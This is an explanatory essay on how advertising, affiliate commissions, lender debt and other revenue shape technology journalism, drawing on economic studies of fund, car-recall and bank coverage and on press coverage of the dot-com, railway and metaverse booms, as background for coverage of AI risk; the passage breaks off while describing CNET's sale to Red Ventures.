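# Commercial Incentives in Technology Journalism and the Coverage of AI Risk

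## How technology news earns money, and what advertising does to coverage

Technology journalism covers computing, the internet, consumer devices and the companies that make them. Artificial intelligence now takes up a large part of it. Reporters describe what new AI systems can do, what investors think their makers are worth, and what harm the systems might cause, from bad medical advice and fraud to mass unemployment and, in the worst forecasts, the loss of human control over AI. Most readers never see inside an AI company (a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) and can't check these reports themselves, so most of what they know about AI's abilities and risks comes from journalists.

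Newsrooms get some of their money from companies they cover. An outlet that depends on clicks has a reason to print frightening stories about AI, while one that depends on technology advertising has a reason to print cheerful ones. Finding out whether these incentives changed what outlets printed takes data, and economists have gathered some of the best data on coverage of other subjects, namely mutual funds, cars and banks.

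### Who pays

Most technology outlets live on several kinds of income at once.

| Income | Who pays | What the payment depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Companies with something to sell | How many people see or click the advertisement, and what sort of people they are |
| Affiliate commissions | Shops and software companies | Readers who follow the outlet's link and then buy or sign up |
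| Subscriptions and memberships | Readers, or their employers | Readers who think the outlet worth renewing |
| Events | Sponsors and ticket buyers | Well-known speakers and an audience the sponsors want to meet |
| Licensing | Other publishers and, lately, AI companies | A contract for use of the outlet's articles |
| Grants | Foundations and other donors | Work that fits the donor's purpose |
| Owner's subsidy | A rich individual or a parent company | The owner's willingness to carry losses |

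Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, PCMag and the games site IGN, still earns most of its revenue from the sources in the first two rows. *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $289.3 million. Of that, $186 million, close to two-thirds, came from advertising and performance marketing, in which the advertiser pays for a result such as a sale. Revenue from these sources had fallen 7.7% in a year. Visits from Google search had fallen about 37%, and the chief executive, Vivek Shah, told analysts that the company was not planning on a recovery. Ziff Davis is suing OpenAI over copyright but is also open to licensing its articles to AI companies.

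Other publishers are already relying on licensing. At People Inc., which owns PEOPLE and Allrecipes, licensing revenue rose 49% to $52.7 million while digital advertising fell 8% (Rijo, 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*).

The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) covers news publishers in general and draws on a survey of 280 editors, chief executives and digital managers in 51 countries and territories. When asked which sources of income they would focus on, 76% named subscriptions and memberships, 68% display advertising, 64% native advertising (paid articles in the style of the outlet's own), 54% events and 18% philanthropy. These percentages don't measure how much money each source brings in. A fifth of the respondents expected substantial income from AI licensing, about half expected a little, and another fifth expected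 none.

Google, which trains AI models, also sends publishers many of their readers, which gives it an influence over them that the table does not show. The Reuters Institute obtained data on more than 2,500 news sites, whose traffic from Google search fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025. The institute could not tell how much of the fall came from the AI summaries that Google now shows above its links.

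Income from readers often compromises coverage less than income from advertisers, but this depends on who the readers are. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued in *Toward a taxonomy of media capture* (2017) that the financial press comes to share the financial sector's outlook partly because its subscribers, as well as its advertisers, come from that sector. An expensive newsletter sold mainly to people who work in AI or invest in it would be in the same position.

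The traditional protection is the editorial firewall, a rule that people who sell advertising or raise money have no say in coverage. Large outlets typically put journalists and sales staff in separate departments, keep unpublished stories from the sales staff, label paid articles, and add a note when a story concerns a company that pays them. The rule stops salespeople from ordering changes, but editors still know who the big advertisers are because they can see the ads on the page. Both departments also answer to the same owner, and at a two-person newsletter the person who sells the sponsorship may also write the story.

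Outlets have a selfish reason to keep advertising separate from coverage. Stiglitz noted that if readers know the separation has broken down, they should believe less of what they read, and the outlet should lose influence. This incentive works only when readers notice. In 1996 *Fortune* accused *Forbes* of making its stories more favorable to please advertisers. *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* responded with an article in which editors at several financial magazines, including its own, said advertisers had no influence on what they published. Economists later found signs of advertiser influence at a group of magazines that included *Kiplinger's*.

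### Four ways money can reach a story

Money can affect coverage through ordinary editorial choices, without anyone giving an order. Suppose an AI company releases a model together with a long document on its safety tests. An editor decides whether to cover the model, the tests, or something else that day. A reporter decides whether to quote the company's head of product, an investor, or a researcher who studies how such models fail. Someone sets the tone, including whether to use the word "breakthrough". Every article also leaves things out, which might include the model's failure rate or the fact that the company advertises with the outlet.

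The result can be slant, a consistent lean for or against someone, without any false sentences. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) illustrates this with an invented example that has become standard. Official figures show unemployment rising from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", reports that 200,000 more people are out of work, quotes an economist hostile to the government, and prints a photograph of a queue for benefits. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight", reports that unemployment inched up by 0.2 points, and quotes a bank's stock market strategist who says it is a good time to buy shares. The first article omits the old unemployment rate, and the second omits the new one. Both would pass a fact-check, so a researcher has to compare many articles from many outlets about the same events to detect this kind of lean.

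Stiglitz described a slower route, which he called cognitive capture. Reporters spend their days with people in the industry they cover, and in time they may come to see it as those people do. They also have reason to follow the crowd, because a reporter who misses a bubble along with everyone else escapes blame, while one who warns of a bubble that never bursts loses standing. Reporters may also hold back for fear of losing interviews and early looks at products, which a company can trade for friendly coverage. Stiglitz thought cognitive capture was the hardest form of capture to prove, and he argued that it occurs but did not measure its extent.

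### A worked example

Advertising money can favour criticism or friendliness, depending on the amounts. The following numbers are invented.

An outlet might choose between a critical story about a company, which would draw 200,000 views, and a friendly one, which would draw 100,000. If advertisers pay $10 per thousand views, then from traffic alone the critical story would earn $2,000 and the friendly one $1,000.

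The company also spends $500,000 a year on advertising with the outlet, and the critical story adds a 1% risk that the company will stop. The expected cost is 1% of $500,000, or $5,000. The story now loses the outlet $4,000 on average.

In general, criticism pays when

(extra views ÷ 1,000) × price per thousand views > added risk × value of the advertiser.

With these numbers, the critical and friendly stories are equally profitable at a risk of 0.2%. If the true risk is 0.1%, the expected cost drops to $500 and the outlet gains $500 by running the critical story. It also gains if the critical story spreads widely, since at 1.1 million views it earns $10,000 more than the friendly one, twice the original expected cost. Subscriptions can make criticism profitable too. If the critical story brings in 60 more new subscribers than the friendly one, at $100 a year each, they add $6,000, and the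 outlet gains $2,000 overall.

Criticizing an advertiser brings a small, nearly certain gain and a small risk of a large loss. An editor who sees only traffic reports will conclude that criticism is profitable. The manager who handles the advertiser's account will see the risk add up. One such story a week for a year, each with a 1% risk of losing the account, gives about a 41% chance of losing it. The firewall exists to keep this calculation away from the editor. A $500,000 account is a quarter of the income of an outlet that earns $2 million a year, but a negligible share of a large newspaper group's.

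### The selection problem, and what readers want

Suppose a survey found that technology sites cover AI companies more favorably when those companies advertise on them. The advertising may have influenced the coverage, or the companies may have chosen sites that already covered them favorably. This selection problem affects nearly every claim about money and news. Reuter and Zitzewitz, whose study of fund advertising is discussed below, illustrate it with a magazine called *Muscle Cars*. If General Motors advertised there more than Toyota did and got better reviews, the most likely reason would be that the magazine's reviewers like muscle cars and General Motors wants to reach people who buy them.

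Product quality can also make advertising seem to improve reviews, because a good product gives a company more reason to advertise and earns good reviews from honest reviewers. Researchers could partly separate these effects for wine because *Wine Spectator* takes advertising and *Wine Advocate* doesn't. After allowing for *Wine Advocate*'s scores, Reuter found that advertisers' wines scored slightly higher in *Wine Spectator*. About half of the difference came from the magazine's practice of retasting some advertisers' wines. The rest may come from honest differences over what makes a good wine.

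The main rival to the advertiser explanation starts from the reader. Mullainathan and Shleifer assumed that people enjoy news that confirms what they already believe, and worked out what a newspaper that wants to maximise its profits would then print. The newspaper receives some data, *d*, adds a slant, *s*, and prints *n* = *d* + *s*. A reader who already holds the belief *b* gets from the paper a satisfaction of

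*ū* − *χs*² − *φ*(*n* − *b*)² − *P*,

where *ū* is the basic value of reading the news and *P* is the price. The number *χ* measures how much the reader dislikes slant as such, and *φ* how much the reader dislikes news that conflicts with the belief. If every reader holds the same belief, the slant that pleases them most is *φ*/(*χ* + *φ*) times the gap between belief and data. Readers who want only information have a *φ* of zero, and the paper gives them the data straight. If the two dislikes are equally strong, the paper prints something halfway. Say that the evidence puts an AI product at 4 on a scale of 10 and the readers are sure it deserves an 8: they will read that it is a 6.

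In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, when readers share the same beliefs, a second newspaper copies the first one's slant and competes on price. Where readers disagree, as they do about politics, rival papers cater to opposite camps, often more extremely than a single paper would, and only someone who reads both gets a balanced picture. The model shows that slant can arise without advertisers, but not how often it does, because Mullainathan and Shleifer didn't measure any actual newspapers.

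This explanation applies best to subjects on which readers already have a view to confirm. The economist Luigi Zingales made this point in a short blog analysis, *Are Newspapers Captured by Banks* (ProMarket, 2016). Readers care a great deal about how a newspaper treats their political party but hardly at all about how bankruptcy law treats derivatives, so a newspaper can please its advertisers on the second subject without annoying its readers. AI coverage probably includes both kinds of subject. Many people have firm opinions on whether AI will take their jobs, but few have any opinion on whether a company set the right threshold in a safety test, so an advertiser or a well-placed source can influence coverage of safety tests with less resistance from readers.

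### Fund advertising and fund recommendations

Mutual funds pool many investors' money, and the companies that run them, known as fund families, advertise heavily in personal finance magazines. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2006, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005) asked whether fund families that bought more advertising in a publication got more recommendations there. They chose funds because a fund's costs and past returns are public, so similar funds can be compared. They collected mentions of funds from January 1997 to December 2002 in three magazines, *Money*, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* and *SmartMoney*, and two newspapers, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

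*Money* published an annual list of 100 recommended funds. In an average year, 83.8% of the fund families that had spent more than $1 million on advertising in the magazine had at least one fund on the list, compared with 7.2% of the families that had not advertised there. Heavy advertisers also run more funds, though, and a single fund had a 3.0% chance of being listed if its family advertised heavily, compared with 1.3% if its family did not advertise. Even that gap could exist without advertisers influencing the list. *Consumer Reports*, which accepts no advertising, also tended to recommend funds from families that spent more than average on advertising, so advertising must be associated with something that reviewers like.

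Reuter and Zitzewitz estimated each fund's chance of a favourable mention in a publication from its fund family's advertising there over the previous twelve months. They held constant the fund's past returns, costs, size, sales charges and Morningstar rating, along with the family's total advertising and the fund's mentions in the other publications. They compared only funds of the same type in the same month.

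The effect appeared in all three magazines. In *Money*, each extra $1 million of advertising raised a fund's chance of a favourable mention by 0.2 percentage points, from a base of 0.5%. The increase was 0.2 points from a base of 0.2% in *SmartMoney*, and 0.1 points from a base of 0.08% in *Kiplinger's*. Reuter and Zitzewitz calculated that eight or nine of the 100 funds on *Money*'s list would have just missed the cut without advertising.

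Neither newspaper showed any such effect. Fund companies supplied 15% of *Money*'s advertising revenue, 16% of *SmartMoney*'s and 28% of *Kiplinger's*, but only 3.8% at the *Journal* and 1.1% at the *Times*. This contrast fits the idea that an advertiser's influence depends on how much of a publication's revenue it supplies. The *Journal* result is weaker evidence because the column Reuter and Zitzewitz tracked carried fund news and seldom made recommendations.

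They also checked whether magazines criticized their advertisers less. Advertisers in *Kiplinger's* and *SmartMoney* got slightly fewer negative mentions, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The magazines gave their advertisers more praise but showed little sign of protecting them from criticism.

Controlling for funds' later returns barely changed the results. This suggests that advertisers' funds were not better in ways that only the magazines' experts could see, since better funds should have gone on to earn higher returns. Fund families that started to advertise in *Money* in the six months before the list came out were also more likely to appear on it than families that had not. In *Kiplinger's*, the evidence that families lost mentions after they stopped advertising was weak. Advertising was not randomly assigned, and Reuter and Zitzewitz conceded that they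 could not entirely rule out other explanations. They still thought that influence, conscious or not, was the most likely one, and their four separate checks make that a reasonable reading.

Readers lost little from this favouritism. A favourable mention drew in new money worth 7% to 15% of a fund's assets over the next year, but the favoured funds did about as well as the ones they displaced. The magazines had a larger fault that was unrelated to advertisers, since readers of *Kiplinger's* and *SmartMoney* would have done better with a list of the cheapest funds. Independence from advertisers did not guarantee good advice either. The domestic stock funds that *Consumer Reports* recommended trailed similar funds by 0.13 percentage points a month, although the gap was no longer statistically significant once Reuter and Zitzewitz adjusted for risk.

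### Car makers and safety recalls

Fund lists are a kind of shopping advice. The nearest equivalent in technology news is the "best AI tools" page, where publishers also earn affiliate commissions, a more direct payment than advertising. Coverage of car safety recalls is closer to coverage of AI risk, because both are news about danger. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) compared car makers' advertising in US newspapers with the same newspapers' coverage of recalls between 2000 and 2014.

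Car recalls let researchers distinguish the influence of advertisers from that of readers, which fund recommendations do not. Manufacturers want as little coverage of a recall as possible, while readers want more because the defective car may be theirs. If newspapers only followed their readers, a paper in a town full of Fords would probably carry plenty of Ford advertising and plenty of news about Ford recalls. Beattie and colleagues instead found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The effect was especially strong for severe recalls, which do the most damage to a manufacturer's reputation and matter most to drivers.

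The bias was smaller where a newspaper competed with other newspapers for readers, and larger where online platforms competed with it for advertising. The first result seems to conflict with Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, in which competition leaves slant unchanged or makes it worse. The two can both be true if the slant has different sources. Readers who want to know about a faulty brake can switch to a rival paper that prints the story, so a paper that omits it risks losing them. But papers have no such reason to challenge readers who want their views confirmed. Whether more competition would improve news about AI therefore depends on which kind of reader is more common.

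Beattie and colleagues also found a link between thinner recall coverage and more fatal accidents, but they called that evidence only suggestive because many other things affect road deaths. As in the fund study, nobody assigned the advertising at random. Their results seem at first to conflict with the fund study, which found no sign of bias at the *Times* or the *Journal*. Car makers may have brought in more of a typical American paper's revenue than fund companies did at those two papers. Readers may also be less likely to complain about a recall story that never ran than about an undeserved recommendation they can see on the page.

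### Banks that lend to newspapers

Newspapers in debt also depend on their lenders' patience. ProMarket published Zingales's small test of whether this affects coverage in Italy, where many newspapers were losing money or deep in debt. The test looked at coverage of two government decisions. The first, in January 2015, forced large cooperative banks to become ordinary companies, which their managers opposed. The second, in April 2016, backed a fund called Atlante to absorb the banks' losses, which the major banks supported. A research assistant scored articles from the first nine days after each decision as favourable, neutral or critical, and Zingales compared the Italian papers with six foreign ones. Italian papers were mildly against the first measure and strongly for the second, while the foreign press leaned the other way both times. The more indebted an Italian paper was, the closer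 its coverage came to the banks' position.

Coverage can be selective without anyone rewriting an article. For example, two regular economic commentators of the *Corriere della Sera*, one of the more indebted papers, criticised the Atlante fund in other publications but wrote nothing about it in the *Corriere*. Zingales thought the data too limited for a strong conclusion. The comparison also assumes that foreign papers had no bias of their own, and it doesn't show which bank had lent to which newspaper.

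In *Media Capture by Banks*, Durante, Fabiani and colleagues (2025) identified the main banks of twenty leading newspapers in France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, and collected 5,184 articles on the quarterly results of 30 European banks between 2013 and 2018. Relative to its coverage of other banks, a newspaper was 19 percentage points more likely to cover its own lender's results when they showed a profit than when they showed a loss. Readers' tastes are unlikely to explain this, because a paper's readers probably don't want news of one particular bank only in its profitable quarters.

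Durante and colleagues did not find the effect everywhere they looked. Loans to a newspaper's parent company made no significant difference. Financial newspapers, which cannot ignore bank results, covered their lenders' losses the same way as other banks' and favoured their lenders only by writing longer articles about their profits. When a lender bought or merged with another company, newspapers were no more likely to report the deal, but their articles were 8% more likely to present it favourably and 7% less likely to mention possible drawbacks. Newspapers with high debts, which could least risk offending a creditor, favoured their lenders more in stories about both bank results and deals.

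## News coverage of the dot-com boom and other technology booms

The personal finance magazines that favoured fund advertisers still got most of their advertising from other kinds of company. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, a group of new magazines relied largely on advertising from the internet companies they covered. That makes them a good place to look for any effect of such advertising on technology journalism. The boom ended more than twenty-five years ago, so researchers can also compare the magazines' coverage with what happened next.

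During the dot-com boom, investors rushed to buy shares in internet companies, many of which had never made a profit. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, peaked on 10 March 2000 at more than double its level a year earlier, according to Poynter (2015). Technology shares then lost about 60% of their value in a year, and the Computer History Museum's *The Dot Com Boom…and Bust* puts the total loss at five trillion dollars.

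### Magazines full of advertising

Web companies spent more than $700 million on magazine advertising in 1999, 348% more than in 1998, according to Salon's *My dot-com business mags have fallen on me* (2000). Much of the money came from venture capitalists, who put almost $25 billion into internet companies that year. David Bunnell, editor of the magazine *Upside*, told Salon that these companies had more money than they knew what to do with, and that advertising was the easiest way to spend it.

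Selling more advertisements also meant publishing more articles, because magazines guaranteed advertisers a fixed mix, often about 45% articles to 55% advertisements. *Business 2.0* started in July 1998 with ten editorial staff and 128 pages. By March 2000 it had 26 staff and 448 pages, about a third more pages per person. That issue reprinted ten of the magazine's old stories word for word. Sara Frankel, who ran an internet start-up and read all these magazines, complained that in many cases they were "basically reprinting press releases" and that she could no longer tell the hype from the real trends.

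Advertising could therefore change coverage without any advertiser asking for a favour. It paid for hundreds of extra pages a month about internet business, and the stretched staff who had to fill them welcomed companies' own announcements.

Individual advertisers had little influence over these magazines. A one-page colour advertisement in *The Industry Standard*, a weekly about the internet economy, cost a little over $16,000. Salon counted more than 160 pages of advertisements in one March 2000 issue and estimated that the issue earned about $1.79 million after a 30% allowance for discounts. Each page brought in roughly 0.6% of that, so an editor risked very little by angering one company. But the magazine could not have survived if readers and advertisers had stopped believing that internet business deserved 300 pages a week. The resulting pressure favoured internet business as a whole,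 unlike the favouritism toward particular firms that Reuter and Zitzewitz measured.

*The Industry Standard*'s reputation fits this picture. Its senior writer Gary Rivlin won a Gerald Loeb Award, a business journalism prize, for a story on AOL Time Warner. Knowledge at Wharton (2001), a business school publication, described the magazine's reporting as "relatively objective and clear-eyed". That is one outlet's opinion, but a magazine could plausibly report honestly on individual companies while devoting far too much space to all of them.

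*The Industry Standard* sold 4,163 pages of advertising in the first half of 2000, more than any other magazine, according to MediaPost's *The Industry Standard Increases Circulation* (2000). It sold 7,558 pages over the full year, an industry record. Then the start-ups lost their investors and stopped advertising. Campaign Asia reported that the magazine's mid-May issue went from 224 advertising pages in 2000 to 29 in 2001. Liu's *Industry Standard to Shut Down, Source Says* (2001) reported that the magazine's advertising revenue for July fell from $12 million to about $2.6 million. Its owner filed for bankruptcy on 27 August 2001.

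Peter Fader, a marketing professor at Wharton, said at the time that people were as interested in the information economy as they had been a year earlier and that the technology was changing just as quickly. Without the advertising, he said, "We'll just have to read less about it." The amount of coverage had depended on start-ups' marketing budgets, and it fell when those budgets shrank.

### Share offerings and the analysts who promoted them

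Newspapers with a broader range of advertisers also increased their coverage of the boom. Theil (2014), in *The Media and Markets*, compared the number of American initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public, with press mentions of them. IPOs peaked in 1996 and then declined, but between 1995 and 2000 mentions rose 307% in major business publications and 731% in *The Wall Street Journal*.

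Theil, a former *Newsweek* editor, concluded that reporters were following the bubble instead of the news. But the numbers could also reflect reader interest. An IPO in 1999 could make its founders billionaires on paper, so more readers may have wanted to hear about it than about a typical offering in 1995.

Theil's more damaging evidence is that reporters often quoted bank analysts as neutral experts, although many worked for the banks that earned fees from the IPOs. In late 1999, 70% of analysts' recommendations were to buy a share and 1% were to sell. Investigators later found that some analysts had privately called shares "junk" while praising them to reporters. These analysts were invested sources, meaning people quoted about a product that they help to build, sell or fund. A reporter can quote such a person accurately and still mislead readers by leaving out their financial interest.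 Reporters' need for access may have made this worse. Dyck and Zingales have argued that reporters trade friendly coverage for inside information, and that this trade is most valuable in a boom.

### Did the press inflate the bubble?

Bhattacharya, Galpin and colleagues (2009) tested the charge against the press in *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble*. They compared press coverage of 458 newly listed internet companies with coverage of 458 matched, newly listed companies from other industries. The matched companies provide a baseline for how the press treats new listings in general, so any difference between the groups should reflect something about the internet.

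The researchers then read all 171,488 news items about these 916 companies from 1996 to 2000, or about 187 per company. They marked each one as good, neutral or bad news, and defined a company's net news over a given period as the number of good items minus the number of bad ones.

Internet companies received more positive coverage than other companies while share prices were soaring, and more negative coverage when prices collapsed. Finance Professor Blog's *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble* (2005) quotes further results from a 2004 draft, which found that internet companies received more good, neutral and bad news than other companies, both before and after the crash. The balance of good over bad news also tended to rise after their shares rose and fall after their shares fell, so journalists were at least partly reacting to the market.

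In the draft, good news also raised a share's risk-adjusted return in the next period, and bad news lowered it. The effect was weaker for internet companies than for the others, especially during the boom. Investors seem to have read positive articles about internet companies with some scepticism.

Bhattacharya and colleagues measured how much this mattered over the whole rise, from 1 January 1997 to 24 March 2000. Returns on internet shares beat those on the other shares by 1,646 percentage points, and news coverage could explain only 2.9% of that gap, or about 48 points.

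This is good evidence against the idea that newspapers inflated the bubble, at least through what they printed about each company. It is weaker evidence about the general mood. An article announcing that the internet had abolished the old rules of business might have persuaded people to buy internet shares, but a count of news about individual companies would not include it. The amount of coverage may also matter more than its tone. *The Long-Run Role of the Media* examines American companies shortly before their IPOs, when strict rules on publicity mean that articles contain little real news. Companies that received more coverage in that period had higher long-term values, and their shares were easier to trade.

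News coverage can also mislead readers without moving prices. A glowing profile of an online grocer that lost money on every order would give readers a false picture of the business even if none of them bought a share because of it. Bhattacharya and colleagues classified news as good or bad, not as true or false. Much of the good news was probably accurate, such as reports that a company had raised $50 million.

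The timing of the coverage does count against the press. Investors needed a warning in 1999, but coverage of internet companies became more negative than coverage of other companies only as prices fell, when investors could already see their losses. According to the draft, the press also exaggerated the bad news after the crash, as it had exaggerated the good news before it. Readers in 2001 may have come away with too low an opinion of the internet.

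The study does not establish whether advertising influenced the coverage. Its totals combine all the outlets, so they cannot be used to tell whether magazines that depended on internet advertising covered internet companies more favorably than newspapers that did not. Any difference could also reflect selection, because internet companies had good reason to advertise in magazines that already covered them favorably.

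### Railway shares in the 1840s

The British railway boom is a test case with a larger conflict of interest and critics who are easier to find. In 1844 and 1845 promoters launched more than 1,000 railway companies. An index of railway shares doubled between mid-1843 and the summer of 1845, before prices crashed that October. In *The Role of the Media in a Bubble*, Campbell, Turner and Walker (2012) used digitized newspapers to study what investors had read.

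The *Railway Times*, the leading paper for railway investors, earned an estimated £14,000 a week from railway companies' advertisements, worth more than £1 million in modern money. Advertisements rose from 15% of its words in 1843 to 54.9% in 1845, while its editorial articles shrank from about 10,700 words a week to about 6,400. *The Times* and *The Economist*, which did not depend on railway advertising in this way, were hostile to the boom. In April 1845 *The Economist* warned that many shareholders were speculators who would be unable to pay when the companies demanded the rest of the money due on their shares. In July *The Times* asked where the money to build the lines would come from.

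After railway shares crashed, the *Railway Times* blamed *The Times* in its leading article for nine weeks in a row. Campbell and colleagues tested this claim by measuring how railway share prices changed in the week after each critical editorial. Prices rose by an average of 0.38% after editorials in *The Times*, and by the same amount after those in *The Economist*. A poor harvest and a rush of new companies that would compete with existing lines better explain the crash.

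They also tested whether positive articles had pushed prices up. Software counted the positive words in each article, and the researchers also scored the articles by hand, rating reports of past events and forecasts separately. They then compared the scores with weekly prices for 591 railway shares. The tone of the *Railway Times* followed the market, as tone did in the dot-com study. Its reports of past events may have affected prices, but its forecasts did not.

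Campbell and colleagues go further and say they found no evidence that the railway press hyped its reporting. They have some grounds for this, since the *Railway Times* could be harsh and called one of the largest schemes a "monster bubble". But its forecasts were consistently more positive than its reports, and its editorials were most positive in 1845, just before the crash. These facts are compatible with hype that investors ignored. The finding about prices is much firmer than the finding about the paper's honesty.

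The railway advertisements themselves may have had more effect than any influence advertisers had on the articles. Each advertisement was a short prospectus that listed respectable supporters and included a form for buying shares. Campbell and colleagues suggest that printing these advertisements made it easier for promoters to launch new companies. An editorial firewall, which only keeps advertisers from influencing articles, would not have prevented this.

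The railway papers lost readers after the crash. The *Railway Times* sold about 355,000 copies in 1845 and 86,000 in 1850, while *The Economist* went from about 150,000 to 199,000. People who had given up on railway shares had less need of a railway paper, so the decline doesn't necessarily show that readers were punishing bad advice. By 1852 companies had nonetheless built most of the network that Britain would use into the twentieth century. *The Economist* had accepted that railways would bring long-term benefits even while it attacked how promoters financed them.

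### The metaverse

The metaverse boom is more recent and has so far been less successful. The word refers to shared virtual worlds, which people might enter through a headset to work, play or shop. Facebook changed its name to Meta in October 2021 to show its commitment to the idea. For *Who Is Invited to the Metaverse* (2024), Maddocks, Siegel and colleagues collected 526 American news articles from May 2021 to May 2022 with "metaverse" in the headline.

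Of the articles, 54% were mainly about how to make money from the metaverse, for instance by selling virtual goods or investing in companies. Another 26% mainly introduced the idea, 11% were about Facebook's part in it, and 5% were about ethics. Early users were already reporting sexual harassment and racism in these virtual worlds, but the articles rarely mentioned it.

Maddocks and colleagues classed 86% of the articles as descriptive, 11% as critical and 3% as a mixture. "Descriptive" covered anything from neutral to positive, so a dry report that a shoe company had opened a virtual shop went into the same category as an enthusiastic one. Two people separately coded a batch of 90 articles and disagreed too often, so they revised their approach and reached acceptable agreement on another 90. One of them then coded the rest alone. The results for subject matter are probably more reliable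 than those for tone, because it is easier to tell that an article is about selling virtual shoes than whether it approves of them.

Other researchers have described the coverage differently. *The Media-verse*, which analyzes the language of mainstream articles, concludes that journalists were overwhelmingly critical and presented the metaverse as a dystopia. That conclusion rests on interpretation, and the 526 articles are a better guide to what an ordinary American reader saw. In *Utopian or dystopian*, Deng and Matthes looked at metaverse news that was popular on social media and found stories about economic prospects alongside stories about an unwanted or threatening future.

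None of this research tested why so many articles were about business. Advertising may be one reason, and another may be that companies were producing most of the news. Coverage jumped after Facebook's announcement, and from January to March 2022 it was largely about what brands were doing. In *AI Hype in Journalism*, the introduction to a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, Dodds, Mine and colleagues (2026) argue that hype grows out of the ordinary routines of journalism and the technology industry. They say journalists both produce hype and expose it, and newsrooms can gain from it directly. For example, according to a summary of the introduction, Associated Press staff relabelled existing automation projects as "AI", which helped them win funding and status.

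Dodds and colleagues focus on how hype works rather than whether it is justified. Their approach helps explain why similar coverage recurs across technology booms. But people reading about the dangers of AI also need to know which claims are true, which a theory of how claims spread can't show.

### From share booms to AI

Coverage of AI probably follows the market as well. If AI companies' valuations are rising, journalists will have more good news to report about them, and if valuations fall, the coverage will become more negative. Neither change would be strong evidence that AI systems had become more useful or more dangerous. Journalists covering AI also need sources with nothing to sell, because the people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that built it.

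During the dot-com boom, hundreds of start-ups advertised in *The Industry Standard*, and the magazine did not depend much on any one of them. AI companies are few, and publishers depend on some of them for licensing income or for readers. A publisher that offends one of these companies could lose far more than a page of advertising. Publishers may therefore find it harder to keep the independence that let *The Times* attack railway promoters. Journalists also have less time to check what they report. Emily Bell, who directs the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia, says in *Journalists are feeding the AI hype machine* that AI is harder to report on than the early internet was, because the news now moves much faster.

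Sorting news into good and bad is also harder with AI. In 1845 a warning about railway shares was plainly bad news for the companies selling them. A warning that an AI model is dangerously capable may hurt the company that built it, or may help it by convincing customers and investors that the model is powerful. Counting positive and negative articles could not distinguish these effects. Investors could see from share prices within a few years how internet companies had fared, but there is no equivalent price for the chance that AI will cause a disaster.

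Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025) note in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* that the word "hype" suggests emptiness and a bubble about to pop. The dot-com boom shows that a technology can matter even if many of the companies selling it fail. Many of the companies that the magazines celebrated were worthless, and people who bought their shares in March 2000 lost most of their money. The internet still went on to change most people's working lives. Dismissing it in 2001 because the press had been so foolish about Pets.com would have been a mistake, and a crash in AI shares would be an equally poor reason to stop worrying about what AI systems can do.

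## Affiliate revenue: CNET under Red Ventures, and paid promotion of AI products

*The Industry Standard* charged companies for pages of advertising whether or not readers bought anything. With affiliate links, the seller pays the publisher only after a reader follows the link and then buys or signs up. This makes a reader who is about to spend money far more valuable to the publisher than one who only wants industry news.

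### From a search to a commission

Someone who searches Google for "best travel credit card" probably wants to get one, so marketers call this a high-intent search. A publisher writes an article to match the phrase and adjusts the page so that Google will rank it near the top, which is called search engine optimization (SEO). The article links to the bank with a code that identifies the publisher. If a reader follows the link and signs up for a card, the bank pays the publisher a commission.

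The Verge reported in January 2023 that affiliate industry sites put the payment for one credit card sign-up at around $250. *The New York Times* had put it as high as $900. Shops pay much less per sale. Amazon pays a small percentage of the price of everything in the reader's cart, including products the article didn't mention.

The same sum can be done for a review of a chatbot, with invented numbers:

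commission income = readers × share who click × share of those who subscribe × commission per subscriber

If 100,000 people read the review and 2% click the link, the company gets 2,000 visitors. If 5% of them subscribe, the publisher earns $10 for each of the 100 subscribers, or $1,000.

An article about the risks of AI has no product to link to, so it earns no commission, though it can still carry advertising. If advertisers pay $10 per thousand views, the risk article and the review each earn $1,000 from advertising with 100,000 readers. The review also earns $1,000 in commissions, so the risk article would need twice as many readers to match it. Credit card commissions are much higher. At $250 per sign-up and the same click and sign-up rates, a credit card explainer with only 4,000 readers earns $1,000 in commissions.

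Commissions could also affect a review's verdict, though less simply than advertising does. If all the chatbots on a list of the five best pay the same commission, the publisher earns the same whichever one the reader picks. But it would lose money by advising readers to buy nothing or to stick with the free version.

The $10 is the least certain number in the example, because chatbot companies may pay publishers no commission. The commissions that reporters documented at CNET came from credit cards, bank accounts and loans, and their articles don't establish whether any AI company pays publishers for new subscribers. If the companies behind the leading chatbots pay nothing, affiliate revenue gives a site no reason to flatter those chatbots, but it does give the site a reason to fill its list with lesser-known tools whose makers pay, and to say little about the free version of a leading chatbot.

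Researchers could identify affiliate links in lists of the best AI tools by checking them for known link patterns. *Endorsements on Social Media* (2018) identified 57 such patterns used by 33 affiliate marketing companies, and found that technology was among the categories with the most affiliate content on YouTube and Pinterest.

### CNET changes owners

CNET has covered technology and reviewed gadgets since the 1990s, and CBS bought it in 2008 for $1.8 billion. CBS interfered with its editorial decisions at least once. In January 2013, according to Poynter (2013), CNET's staff were about to give their top award at the Consumer Electronics Show to the Hopper, a Dish Network video recorder that let viewers skip commercials. CBS, which was suing Dish over the Hopper, made the staff drop the product and vote again, and the reporter Greg Sandoval resigned. CBS was protecting another of its businesses,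 and commissions played no part.

Red Ventures, a South Carolina marketing company, bought CNET and several smaller sites in 2020 for $500 million and took on debt to do it. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Red Ventures' other sites, such as Bankrate and The Points Guy, made most of their money from automated advertising and affiliate links. CNET had relied more on advertising that its staff sold directly to companies.

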